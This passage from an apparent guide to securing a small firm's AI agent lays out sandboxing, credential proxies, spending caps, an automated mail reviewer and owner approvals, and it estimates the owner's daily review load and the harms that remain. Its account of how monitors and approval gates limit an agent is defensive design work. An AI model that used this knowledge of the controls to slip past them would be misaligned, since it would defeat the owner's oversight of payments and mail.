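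Anthropic **matches isolation to the user's ability to judge**, which is why it gives office workers a sealed virtual machine instead of relying on approval prompts. But the tester study found that people who could understand a command may still not read it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings indicate. Like Mitchell and colleagues, it recommends testing reviewers with planted errors. The ability to judge also varies more by action than by person. The firm's owner may be unable to read a shell command but knows as well as anyone whether the firm owes the landlord rent this month.

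These principles are easier to reconcile when the owner applies them to one tool at a time. The owner can remove any access the tool doesn't need, have code check whatever can be verified from the records, and reserve personal review for irreversible actions that depend on something only the owner knows.

### An allocation for the firm's agent

| Tool | Environment | Policy rule | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
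| Search and read mail | A separate invoice mailbox without payroll messages | Allow | None |
| Look up a supplier | Read-only access to the records | Allow | None |
| Save a draft | Drafts folder only | Allow | None, since nothing has left the firm |
| Send a message | Mail credential in a proxy, and a half-hour hold | Alert the owner to any new outside recipient | An automated reviewer reads the full text, and the owner decides on messages it blocks |
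| Pay an invoice | An account topped up to €2,000 a day, with its credential in a proxy | Refuse payments above the daily cap or to a changed account number, and match each payment to an order that staff placed | The owner approves more than €500 a day to one supplier, any new supplier, and any payment without a matching order |

The spending cap appears twice because the two versions fail for different reasons. The top-up no longer limits spending if refunds arrive in the account, and the coded rule misses any payment that takes another route. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that buy and sell, likewise recommends enforcing spending limits where the credential is held and keeping custody of the money separate from the agent's reasoning.

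Payments have no automated reviewer because code can compare them exactly with supplier records and staff orders. Both are stored as tables and are independent of the invoice, which an attacker might forge. Zanolini concedes that models are unnecessary where every source is structured in this way. Outgoing mail has no fields that code can compare like this, so a model reviews it.

The standing instructions still determine how good the agent's drafts are and how often it triggers a gate. They should cover the cases the owner settled in advance, such as what the agent may tell customers about staff. The evening script checks that the agent has paid every invoice due that day, the one requirement no gate can enforce. To revoke access, the owner cancels both credentials, which also stops any messages still waiting in the hold.

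The number of prompts depends on the firm's volume of work. Suppose that the automated reviewer blocks one message in 20, that one payment a day exceeds the €500 threshold, and that every second day a payment goes to a new supplier or lacks an order:

| Tool | Calls per day | Decisions for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | 60 | 0 |
| Look up a supplier | 15 | 0 |
| Save a draft | 20 | 0 |
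| Send a message | 20 | 1 |
| Pay an invoice | 6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 121 | 2.5 |

The median decision took 33 seconds with the best prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study. At that rate, approving every call would take 67 minutes a day. The 2.5 decisions take about a minute and a half, plus a glance at each alert about a new recipient.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes a related measure, the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k interventions by a person. If each message and each payment counts as a task, every task succeeds, and no task needs more than one decision, the firm's agent completes about 90% of its tasks without intervention. The measure assumes that the person would approve every request, so it counts interruptions but does not measure the harm they prevent.

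The least certain assumption is the reviewer's false-block rate. If the reviewer blocked 30% of acceptable messages, close to the rate Ji and colleagues found for Claude Code on deliberately difficult requests, the owner would have six messages a day to decide on instead of one, which would still be manageable. The owner could also drop the €500 threshold and approve all six daily payments, which would make seven decisions a day under the original assumptions. That is probably the better choice for a firm this small, because the owner would also see small invoices that a supplier has cancelled by phone. With 60 payments a day, the threshold would be necessary.

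### Harms that remain

Some wrong payments match every record. The firm may have stopped using a supplier without removing it from the list, or a supplier may bill twice for one order if the rule doesn't mark orders as paid. A tricked or dishonest employee can also place an order that should not exist, and the agent will then correctly pay the invoice. Zanolini excludes such requests from his results and suggests requiring two people to authorise them. In the firm, that would mean a second signature on orders above some amount, which is a control on staff rather than on the agent.

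More of the remaining risk comes from mail. The automated reviewer will miss some private details, and nobody has measured how many it would miss in a small firm's correspondence. The owner gets no alert if the recipient is already known, so the half-hour hold passes unnoticed. An accurate, polite message with no private data can also hurt the firm, for example by apologizing in a way that admits liability. The owner could catch patterns across many messages by reading a sample each week, but only after the messages have been sent.

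If the account limit works, wrong payments can cost at most €2,000 a day, or €20,000 if the owner is on holiday for ten working days and the top-ups continue. Pausing the top-ups would reduce that to whatever is in the account. No setting caps the damage from a single email, so the owner would gain more from keeping sensitive messages out of the agent's mailbox than from any further check on what it sends.
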